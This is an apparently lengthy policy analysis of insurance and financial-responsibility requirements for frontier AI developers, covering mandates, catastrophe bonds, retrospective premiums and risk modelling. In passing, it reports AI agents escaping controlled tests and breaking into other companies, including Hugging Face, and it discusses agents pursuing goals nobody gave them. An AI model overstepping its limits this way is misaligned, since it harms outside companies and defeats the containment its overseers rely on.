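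Cyber insurers also struggle to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they supply after an attack sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could come out in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability insurance for AI to work similarly for many risks, helping developers limit what they owe without making their systems much safer.

The fuel-tank results do not refute this, because the risk of a tank leaking is much easier to judge. An insurer can find out a tank's age and whether it has one wall or two, and engineers agree that old steel corrodes. Leaks are also hard to hide. Owners faced federal fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report one, and buyers usually test the soil before buying a site. Insurers of AI developers have nothing comparable yet. Schwarcz and Wolff would begin with mandatory reports of risks and incidents, such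 as those California required in 2025, to give insurers and regulators data.

Insurers would still face pressure to be lenient if insurance were compulsory, because developers could choose the least demanding insurer. Trout expects insurers to do the most good in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers do not punish a company for those as they do for a faulty product. His argument is plausible, but the best studies concern small, frequent accidents.

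### Rare disasters and very rich firms

Yin and colleagues could detect a change in Michigan because its tanks leaked well over a thousand times a year. Suppose a catastrophe at an AI developer happens on average once a century, and a new requirement halves the risk. There would be about an 86% chance of seeing no catastrophe over the twenty years centered on the change. Researchers would have to study smaller events instead, such as failed safety tests, and hope that whatever prevents those also prevents catastrophes.

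The insurer's incentives also depend on how the loss compares with the policy limit. When a leak costs $125,000 and the policy pays up to $1 million, the insurer gains from making leaks rarer or smaller. Like the nuclear pool, an insurer of AI developers would have little reason to limit the damage from an accident that costs far more than the policy limit.

The lack of response among large Texas producers suggests that a requirement well within a firm's means will change little, at least through the threat of bankruptcy. But whether a firm can cover its liabilities depends on the harm it could cause as well as its wealth. A developer worth $500 billion resembles a large Texas producer if its worst accident would cost $20 billion, but a small one if it would cost $5 trillion. The $20 billion that Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company is only 0.4% of a $5 trillion loss.

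## How much cover frontier AI developers can buy, and how much has been proposed

Trout based his limit of $20 billion for one company on the largest policies in other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. AI developers cannot buy nearly that much cover. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the largest developers are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

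Insurers have the money to cover frontier AI developers. By Trout's figures, the capital behind American property and liability insurance is about $1.1 trillion, so a $2 billion policy for each of five developers would put less than 1% of it at risk. Insurers hold back because they have little data for setting a price, and because one fault could bring claims against several developers at once.

### What insurers cover and exclude

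The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that ordinary business policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it.

A developer typically relies on three such policies. Technology errors and omissions insurance pays when a customer sues over a faulty product, general liability insurance pays for injuries and property damage, and some cyber policies may pay if a developer's AI agent worsens a data breach. Trout wrote in 2025 that brokers generally expected these policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false information from chatbots. If a policy's wording is unclear, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

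Existing policies offer less protection against catastrophes. Trout says that they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also pay far less for a single claim than their headline limit.

Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI from policies that had not mentioned it. Verisk, which writes standard forms used by much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That count overstates how much cover insurers have withdrawn, because they can file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically,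 so its filings may not mean it plans to use the exclusions.

The broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh has a commercial reason to object because it makes money by placing cover, but exclusions would also expose clients to more disputes over which losses count as AI losses.

Some policies written specifically for AI cover only a model that the buyer has declared, used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain. Either restriction would be a problem for a frontier developer, which releases new models every few months and cannot fully explain any of them.

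### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before offering shares to the public. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warned in the filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warned that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

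Companies selling shares commonly disclose a long list of risks, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is firmer evidence because the loss has already happened. The cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising, and the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to repay someone else's losses without limit.

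The filing also changes the answer to whether Anthropic is judgment-proof. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion liability might bankrupt the company unless it could raise more money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand, but he also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. If an accident cut off Anthropic's revenue, its suppliers might compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

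As long as the company has that much cash, a $2 billion policy would add only about 1.5% to the money available to victims. The main reason to require one is therefore what the insurer would do before an accident.

### A $2 billion mandate for a few developers

Trout compares two ways of writing an insurance mandate.

| | The mandate he opposes | The mandate he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
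| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Amount | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for threats such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Insurer | Any, including a captive | A highly rated one that insures more than its own parent |

Trout objects that the $100 million version would change little. Insurers entering a new market usually sell small policies, wait for claims and adjust their prices. They learn a lot this way about chatbot errors, which are frequent, but almost nothing about a catastrophe that has never happened. A $2 billion loss could hurt an insurer so badly that it would have to study the danger beforehand. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers pay much more attention to policies above roughly $100 million.

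He would bar captive insurers because the largest companies would otherwise use them to insure themselves. Alphabet and Microsoft already own captives. If four of five developers insured themselves, no outsider would inspect those four, and an outside insurer could sell only to the fifth. That developer would probably pay a very high price or find no cover at all.

The obstacle is the limited supply of insurance. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much past $500 million. By comparison, typical cyber cover costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and the nuclear pool charges about 0.2% for its $500 million policy at a site with one reactor.

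At 6% to 10% of the limit, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Before expenses, a 10% premium would cover a total loss every ten years, and a 6% premium would cover one about every 17 years. Insurers may expect total losses to be rarer than that, because they also charge for uncertainty and for the capital they set aside. These are informal estimates from 2025, and Trout works for a company with an interest in the market, but they are the most specific prices published for this kind of cover.

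At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Expected claims would probably rise much less than the limit. In the earlier Pareto example, with one incident a year and a tail index of 1, expected claims rise from $49 million to $63 million when the limit rises from $500 million to $2 billion. Most of the higher premium would pay insurers to tie up more capital against an event they can't estimate.

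### Creating an insurer that does not exist

Trout suggests two ways for the government to fill the gap. It could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own and that returns surplus premiums to them. If they refused, it could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, in which insurers share a risk that few of them want, and compel the industry to take part. Trout expects a mutual to charge less and invest more in safety. Developers could also lend it engineers with expertise that insurers lack.

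An industry can discipline its own members, as nuclear power has done. Utilities that belong to the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

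AI developers would be less comfortable working together than American nuclear utilities, which mostly served separate territories and so had little to lose by sharing safety methods. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let engineers from rival companies examine their unreleased models.

A new mutual would also start without reserves. If one technique defeated the safeguards of all five members, the mutual could owe $10 billion in its first year. It could buy reinsurance, but reinsurers may be as wary of the risk as ordinary insurers. Otherwise the members would have to supply the capital themselves, and much of the $2 billion behind each policy would be their own money. Each member would still have a stake in the others' safety, which it would not have with a captive.

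Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If developers were liable only for negligence, Trout warns, a single insurer for all of them might prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because stricter standards would make its customers liable more often. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for the harm whatever the industry standard was, so it would gain from any cost-effective precaution.

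In 2024 Trout proposed that kind of liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap. He thought a cap much above $200 billion would be unlikely to make developers take more care and would mostly lead them to reduce their activity. His suggested cap was far higher than the $2 billion of cover he later suggested requiring, and a developer would have to pay any liability between the two amounts itself.

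### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil would have the government set minimum amounts of cover for different circumstances, but he suggests no figure. His essay is mainly about who should judge whether a developer is safe.

Weil cites the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down, and Weil argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it was accountable to those insurers. American car insurers similarly fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. As a counterexample, Weil points to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had reason to rate securities generously because the companies issuing them chose and paid the agencies.

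Under his scheme, an insurer would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time. It would set the premium using evidence available before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer had deployed its models. A new frontier training run or a decision to let the public download a model would trigger a new assessment. A developer that was hard to evaluate would pay more, so it could save money by being more open.

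The scheme depends on insurers losing money when they are too lenient, but for rare events they might not lose it for a long time. An insurer that ignored a danger with a 2% chance of happening each year would have about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without a claim, and it could undercut more careful rivals throughout. Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep direct government oversight of extreme risks.

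He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce uninsurable losses too. This is convincing for the attack on Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, because weak containment could also lead to something much worse. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where there may be no series of smaller claims to prompt action. An insurer covering all of a developer's liabilities might focus mostly on copyright, which dominates the lawsuits so far. Trout's policy avoids this by covering only catastrophes, but his insurer might then go decades without a claim to learn from.

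### Paying for losses above the insurable layer

For harms that private insurers cannot cover, Weil would make every frontier developer liable for a share of the losses from a catastrophe caused by any of them, as reactor owners are under the Price-Anderson Act. The government could share losses above that. His model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, whose limit of $100 billion a year Congress could change for AI.

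In the last part of his plan, courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after a near miss. Suppose that each year a careless practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5 million accident that nearly becomes one. The catastrophe's expected cost is $100 million a year. For the developer to bear that cost through near misses alone, a court would have to award about $10 billion each time.

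This would give the developer a strong incentive while it was still solvent and the courts still worked, which may not be true after the catastrophe. However, the award would be 2,000 times the harm done, and American courts have often cut awards with far lower multiples. The court would also have to trust an estimate of how close the accident came to disaster. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion.

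### Can an insurer recognise a careful developer?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do what Trout and Weil want from them. They cite the poor data and crude questionnaires of cyber insurance, and add that most insurers are unlikely to employ people who can audit an AI system. An outside firm could do the audit, but brokers and customers would press the insurer to keep it light. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits.

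Trout's narrow mandate addresses part of this. Unlike cyber insurers, which have many customers who can easily leave, his insurer would have a handful who couldn't switch to another insurer. If five developers each paid $120 million a year in premiums, the insurer could spend a tenth of the total, $60 million, on testing each year. It could also refuse cover until a developer fixed a fault, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step besides a password.

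The disagreement over safeguards is harder to resolve. Money for testing helps only if the tests measure the danger, and Trout calls the difficulty of pricing each company's risk "undeniable". He makes the weaker claim that an insurer that knew only the size of a developer's operations could still charge larger developers more, which would discourage developers from growing too fast even if it didn't make them more careful.

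That effect looks small at the prices insurers mentioned. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. A premium of $120 million to $200 million would be 0.2% to 0.3% of that. The price alone would hardly slow such a company down, so the effect on safety would have to come from the conditions attached to the cover, and the insurer would need to know what conditions to set.

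Trout also notes that a government agency would face the same shortage of expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that regulators would struggle, but still prefer to start with mandatory reporting. They suggest that if the government had required reports of cyber incidents 20 years earlier, insurers would know much more today. Reporting is compatible with insurance, and AI insurers would be among those who benefit most from it.

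### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers will not carry the risk, investors might do so through catastrophe bonds. Reinsurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and the plan that AI Frontiers published in January 2026 would adapt them for AI.

A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum, much like a premium. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the losses. The main advantage over an insurance policy is that the money is already set aside, so payment does not depend on an insurer staying solvent after a disaster.

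The plan assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, $50 million in total. Investors would want 10% to 14% a year, so these payments would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The plan suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors grew more confident.

The $10 million is a guess at what developers might be willing to spend, based on a comparison with their safety budgets, and isn't linked to the possible harm. The first bonds would provide only $70 million to $100 million per developer, no more than the mandate Trout considers too shallow. Covering $2 billion at those rates would cost $200 million to $280 million a year, more than insurers' estimated prices imply.

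Choosing what triggers payment is difficult. Investors could pay after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would be fast, but the event might not match the harm. Another option in the plan is to pay when industry-wide losses pass a set level. This avoids arguments about who was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

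The plan relies on an independent index of each developer's safety, not on inspections by bondholders. The index, which the plan compares to credit ratings, would raise or lower the developer's payments. Weil's objection to rating agencies would apply to the index if developers chose and paid the people who compiled it. But bond investors would have money at stake and could demand a better index.

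Investors might also lose twice, because an AI catastrophe would probably lower the price of technology shares on the same day that it wiped out the bonds. The plan suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It adds that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign that the danger is greater than regulators assume, but the bonds could equally fail to sell because investors did not understand them.

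### The case against requiring cover

Opponents of a mandate can argue that it would add little. The largest developers can already pay $20 billion, and the worst losses would exceed any policy. A $2 billion requirement would therefore matter most for accidents that these companies could afford anyway.

Smaller companies would find it much harder to comply. In mid-2025, Trout put annualised revenue at about $100 million for Cohere and about $30 million for Mistral, so neither could have paid $120 million a year. He answers that his mandate covers only the few companies at the frontier and that the required cover could vary with a company's activity. But a newcomer has to spend heavily to reach the frontier before it earns much revenue, and the mandate would add to its costs at that point.

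Scaling the requirement down could leave too little cover. If Cohere spent 0.3% of that revenue on cover, the same share as Anthropic at the higher price, its budget would be $300,000 a year. At a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, this would buy $3 million to $5 million of cover. A small developer that let anyone download a dangerous model could cause far more harm than that.

A mandate would also give insurers a veto, because a developer that none of them would cover would have to stop. Ship and petrol station owners eventually found new sellers of cover, but Trout's plan deliberately produces a single insurer. He suggested in 2024 that a mutual or regulated premiums could keep it from overcharging. But a mutual would let the leading developers decide whether a new rival could get insurance and at what price. Such a mandate would need to let developers appeal to a regulator or guarantee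 their right to buy cover.

A more general objection is that AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay the developers. A company that must pay for the harm it causes but cannot charge for all the good it does will develop less AI than it should. Trout accepts some of this argument and so supports a cap on liability, partly to keep premiums affordable.

Weil replies that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford its premiums. If a company has to change direction because it can't afford them, he sees this as evidence that the activity was not worth the risk. His conclusion would follow if the premium equalled the expected harm. But at 6% to 10% of the limit, much of the premium may pay for the insurers' uncertainty instead, and such a charge can shut down a worthwhile activity, as the two chemical plants showed.

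A lack of insurance can also slow AI down. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policy to help build an insurance market that speeds up the use of AI. Businesses are more likely to use a system if somebody will pay when it fails. An insurance mandate for developers might help by pushing insurers to study AI, or it might use up the limited cover that insurers are willing to offer.

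The argument that small developers cannot afford cover is a good reason to limit a mandate to the few companies that can. Cost is a weak objection for those companies. A stronger objection is that a mandate might achieve little if an insurer with a few large customers cannot learn which precautions work.

### What legislators have proposed

The amounts above, from $100 million to $5 billion, come from researchers and advocates, while legislators have mostly pursued other tools. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed auditors, who would report to federal overseers. Weil writes that connecting their audits to insurance would require an amendment.

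Several states have considered the same model. Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five auditing organisations, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. Virginia told a state commission to study the idea. The version of California's SB 813 that Weil describes offered certified developers protection from some lawsuits. Such protection weakens financial responsibility, because a developer with less liability has less to insure.

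California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which created the state's mandatory reports, caps a developer's fine at $1 million even if an incident causes over 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. The act does not require developers to show that they could pay victims. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it focused on transparency, whereas an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 had focused more on liability.

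Insurance could play a role even without a mandate. The investor David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that it could strengthen AI companies' voluntary agreement on safety controls. If a company reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, he said, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to refuse to cover the company's directors and officers. They would then risk their own money if they ignored the problem, but that risk might also lead them to discourage written reports.

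## The four methods applied to a frontier AI developer

Suppose a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of computing power ("compute") to train its latest AI model. The company earns $20 billion a year, has 200 million users and holds $30 billion in cash. It runs the model on its own servers and does not release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Five other companies compete with it at the frontier. All six companies and their figures are imaginary.

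### Compute, revenue and users as size measures

A size measure needs a rate, like the oil law's $2,500 a ton, and there is no record of AI losses that could be used to set one. The rates here are chosen to give the $2 billion that Trout favours: $4 million for every 10²⁴ operations of training, 10% of annual revenue, or $10 per user. All three measures give the same amount for this developer, but they give different amounts for each of two competitors.

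| Company | Compute, revenue, users | By compute | By revenue | By users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 5 × 10²⁶, $20 billion, 200 million | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Seller of coding agents to businesses | 5 × 10²⁶, $40 billion, 20 million | $2 billion | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Publisher of free models | 2 × 10²⁶, $0.5 billion, 5 million | $800 million | $50 million | $50 million |

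A developer that releases its model weights for free may pose the greatest danger, because anyone can download them and strip out the safeguards. Yet methods based on revenue or user numbers would set the smallest amounts for it, because people who run a downloaded copy pay the company nothing and are not counted as its users. These methods also do not account for a model that has no customers yet. For example, the AI agents that escaped controlled tests in 2026 and attacked other companies were not serving customers at the time.

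Compute is the best measure for these companies, but it becomes less reliable as training methods change. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text, then post-train it to improve it at particular tasks. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training techniques let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

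If the developer made the same change, its required amount would fall from $2 billion to about $220 million for an equally capable model. A cut-off has the same problem. California's vetoed 2024 bill set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The $202 million model in Epoch AI's illustration would exceed that threshold, while the equally capable $22 million model would be far below it.

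A legislator could count all the compute a company uses for research, including experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on this compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the required amount would have risen even as the final training run shrank. But Epoch AI reached the 2024 figure by spreading the cost of research computers over two years, and spreading it over four would make the total about $7 billion. It is also unclear whether a small model's compute should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data.

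The figures are also hard for anyone outside the company to check, whereas a surveyor can measure a ship's hull. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the three jurisdictions it compared rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

The rate would also need constant revision. According to the same paper, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a fixed rate would raise the developer's required amount from $2 billion to $32 billion in two years. Adjusting the rate every three years, as the Coast Guard has struggled to do for inflation, would be much too slow.

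A further weakness is that training is only one source of capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model can do more if it attempts a problem many times, reasons for longer or runs in software that gives it tools and memory. A capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute when it runs. At the rate above, the required financial responsibility would be $4 million instead of $400 million.

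Danger can also grow between annual reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed the attack in none of 15 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, released the following April, completed it in six of ten.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out models that need a closer look. This seems the right use for a size measure in AI. Every company above a cut-off would have to hold cover, and another method would set the amount.

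### What insurers would sell this developer

The test for large reactors would require a developer to carry as much cover as insurers will sell on reasonable terms. Munich Re's policy for AI errors pays up to $50 million, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The developer's primary layer would therefore probably be between those figures.

The size of the primary layer depends on what counts as a reasonable price. A $500 million policy priced at 6% to 10% of its limit would cost the developer at most 0.25% of its revenue, which is reasonable as a share of revenue. But by Trout's figures, ordinary insurance against faulty technology products costs 0.3% to 3% of the limit. A regulator who compared the policy with those prices might conclude that no catastrophe cover was available at a reasonable cost, in which case the primary layer would be zero.

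The terms of an insurance policy matter as much as its price. Bloomberg Law describes one policy form that defines AI as a system using "human-defined objectives". An insurer could argue that this excludes an agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, which is one of the dangers lawmakers care about most. A law that used the market test would also have to specify what the policy must cover, and insurers would probably insure smaller amounts if they could not exclude the worst cases.

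The best argument for a primary layer is that it would lead to an inspection. According to Hindustan Times, insurers often test AI models in simulations before selling policies for them.

### Sharing $15 billion among six developers

Retrospective premiums could provide much more money than insurance. In nuclear power, they can raise about $15 billion across 95 reactors. Six AI developers would each have to contribute $2.5 billion to match that, almost 16 times the maximum for one reactor.

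The $2.5 billion share is an eighth of the developer's annual revenue. If the developer could pay over about six years, as reactor owners can, it would owe about $390 million a year. Equal shares would be much harder on a small competitor, so the table also shows the $15 billion divided in proportion to revenue.

| Company's annual revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
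| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.17 billion |
| $40 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.33 billion |
| $20 billion (the developer) | $2.5 billion | $1.67 billion |
| $9 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.08 billion |

With equal shares, the smallest company would owe two and a half years of revenue. Setting shares in proportion to revenue fixes this, and revenue is fairly easy to check in a company with audited accounts.

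Members of a small group have a stronger incentive to limit harm than members of a large one. A reactor owner saves about one cent in retrospective premiums for each dollar by which it reduces the harm from its own accident. A developer in a group of six with equal shares would save about 17 cents, unless the accident was so large that every member still owed the maximum. Each company would also have much more reason to object if a competitor was careless.

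But a small group is fragile. If the company that caused the accident went bankrupt, one-sixth of the money would be lost if shares were equal, and as much as one-third if shares followed revenue and that company was the largest. An AI disaster might also frighten investors away from all six companies just when they needed to raise money. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring each company to keep a letter of credit for one year's instalment, about $260 million for the developer if shares followed revenue.

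Nothing ties the $15 billion to AI, and six companies with combined revenue of $180 billion could afford to owe more.

### A bond for a failed developer's model

A job estimate could price some of the work that follows an accident or a bankruptcy, but not the harm to outsiders. After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators began to require insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor, now at least $1.06 billion per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This insurance is separate from the money for compensating the public.

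The clearest job for an AI developer is securing the weights if the company fails. A bankrupt company may lose its security staff within weeks, but thieves and foreign governments would still want the model. Suppose the regulator plans to have a contractor find every copy of the weights and guard them until a court approves a sale to a responsible owner or orders them deleted. The prices below are invented.

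| Task | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find every copy of the weights | 40 specialists for 3 months at $50,000 a month each | $6.0 million |
| Guard the copies | 60 staff for 24 months at $40,000 a month each | $57.6 million |
| Run secure storage | 24 months at $1 million | $24.0 million |
| Delete the copies and check the deletion | Contractor's price | $8.4 million |
| Total | | $96.0 million |

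Adding 25% for management, profit and unexpected problems brings the performance bond to $120 million. At the prices Boyd reported for surety bonds, it would cost the developer $1.2 million to $1.8 million a year. Each extra year of guarding would add about $51 million to the bond. The estimator should count no income from selling the weights, as with scrap at a mine, because there may be no buyer.

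The cost depends more on the plan than on the prices. If the plan also kept the model running for 30 days so that hospitals and other customers could switch to another one, the regulator would have to pay for the computers. At $6 billion a year, that would cost about $500 million, four times the rest of the bond.

A bond would be useful because the company's other creditors could not reach the money. But it would not give the regulator control of the weights, which may be a failed developer's most valuable asset. Creditors would press for a sale to the highest bidder, so the law would also have to give the regulator power over the sale. Oddly, the method would also set a bond close to zero for a company that publishes its weights, because there would be nothing left to guard.

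The cost of cleaning up after an attack is harder to estimate in advance, because a contractor could estimate the cost per company but nobody could estimate how many companies would be affected. Suppose an AI agent breaks into other companies' systems, and it costs $150,000 per company to notify the people affected and restore the data. The total would be $300 million for 2,000 companies and $3 billion for 20,000.

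Insurers think they can do part of this job. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy from January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy may pay the costs of responding to an incident and correcting an AI system's wrong outputs. But each policy would cover only one business that uses AI, while a developer could face thousands of such claims at once.

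### A modelled AI accident

To use the FAA's method, a regulator would have to make several choices that launch regulators face in a simpler form:

- Which accidents to include. A rocket can hurt bystanders in only a few ways, mainly through falling debris, explosions and toxic fumes.
- How likely each accident is, with no launch records or physics to help.
- How much of the harm a court would charge to the developer when criminals misused its model.
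- How much money to count for each casualty.
- How small the chance of a loss above the required amount must be.

Suppose the regulator settles on four scenarios for the developer. Again, the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Loss | Chance in a year | Chance of a loss at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update destroys customers' data | $300 million | 5% | 6.22% |
| Criminals use the model for mass ransomware | $3 billion | 1% | 1.22% |
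| Attackers use it to shut down a power grid | $40 billion | 0.2% | 0.22% |
| Terrorists use it to make a pathogen, with 100,000 casualties at $3 million each | $300 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The required amount is the largest loss whose chance in the last column meets the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 20 a year, the required amount is $300 million. It rises to $3 billion at 1 in 100, $40 billion at 1 in 1,000, and $300 billion at 1 in 10,000. The choice of threshold can therefore multiply the amount a thousandfold, even when the evidence is the same.

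The required amount also depends on the other choices. If the grid attack were five times as likely, the amount at the 1-in-100 threshold would rise from $3 billion to $40 billion. If a court would hold the developer liable for only a quarter of the harm that criminals do, the $40 billion falls to $10 billion. Raising the value of a casualty to $9.6 million, the government's 2016 figure for a life saved, brings the cost of the pathogen to $960 billion, but this changes the required amount only if the threshold is low enough to include the pathogen.

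Researchers have begun to estimate such numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits each scenario into how often someone starts it, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm follows. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. It surveys human experts and also tries using language models as experts, because human panels are hard to run for every new scenario. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries.

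To estimate cyber risk in dollars, Anterola and colleagues started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They then estimated how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would increase the number of attacks and their chance of success. They found that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require limiting access to about 1.5% of what the public would have through an open paid service. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

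That result depends heavily on the starting figure, whose 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm would be about $13 billion to $135 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which would give about $2.2 billion of added harm. Anterola and colleagues reject the FBI figure as far too low because many victims never report a crime. They also say that their other inputs are illustrative guesses.

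The test results used in such a model are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be from 3% to 56%. Errors in the estimates for each stage also compound when an attack has several stages. If an attack has five stages, a 70% chance of success at each gives a 17% chance that the whole attack succeeds, while an 80% chance at each gives 33%.

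Even a perfect version of this estimate would not give a required amount, because it is an average over all attacks in a year, while the FAA's method requires the size and probability of a single rare accident. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical estimate.

Their model usefully reflects how a developer releases its product. It assigns a value of 1 to public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 to access for vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 to published weights. A developer could then lower its required amount by vetting its customers, much as a launch company can by choosing a safer flight path. But a regulator would need to know how often vetting fails, how easily users get around the safeguards and how well the company protects its weights. Only an audit with access to the company's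 records could establish that.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic problem that a probability calculation assumes a complete list of possible events, which nobody can write for frontier AI. It proposes that one group keep inventing detailed disaster scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. Keeping the groups apart should stop the scenario writers from getting attached to their own scenarios.

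Their example is a survey under the federal terrorism insurance programme. In 2024, insurers were asked to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the southwest. An AI regulator could likewise describe one disaster and ask all six developers and their insurers to estimate their losses from it. The required amount would be the estimated loss, so nobody would have to agree on the disaster's probability. The political choice would be more visible, because the regulator would be deciding which disaster developers must be ready to pay for.

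### The methods compared

| | Size measure | Market test | Cost of a job | Modelled accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount for the developer | $2 billion, at rates chosen to give that figure | Up to about $500 million, plus retrospective premiums | $120 million | $300 million to $300 billion |
| Data needed | Compute records, accounts or user counts | Insurers' offers, prices and terms | A plan and contractors' prices | Scenarios, probabilities, harm and legal liability |
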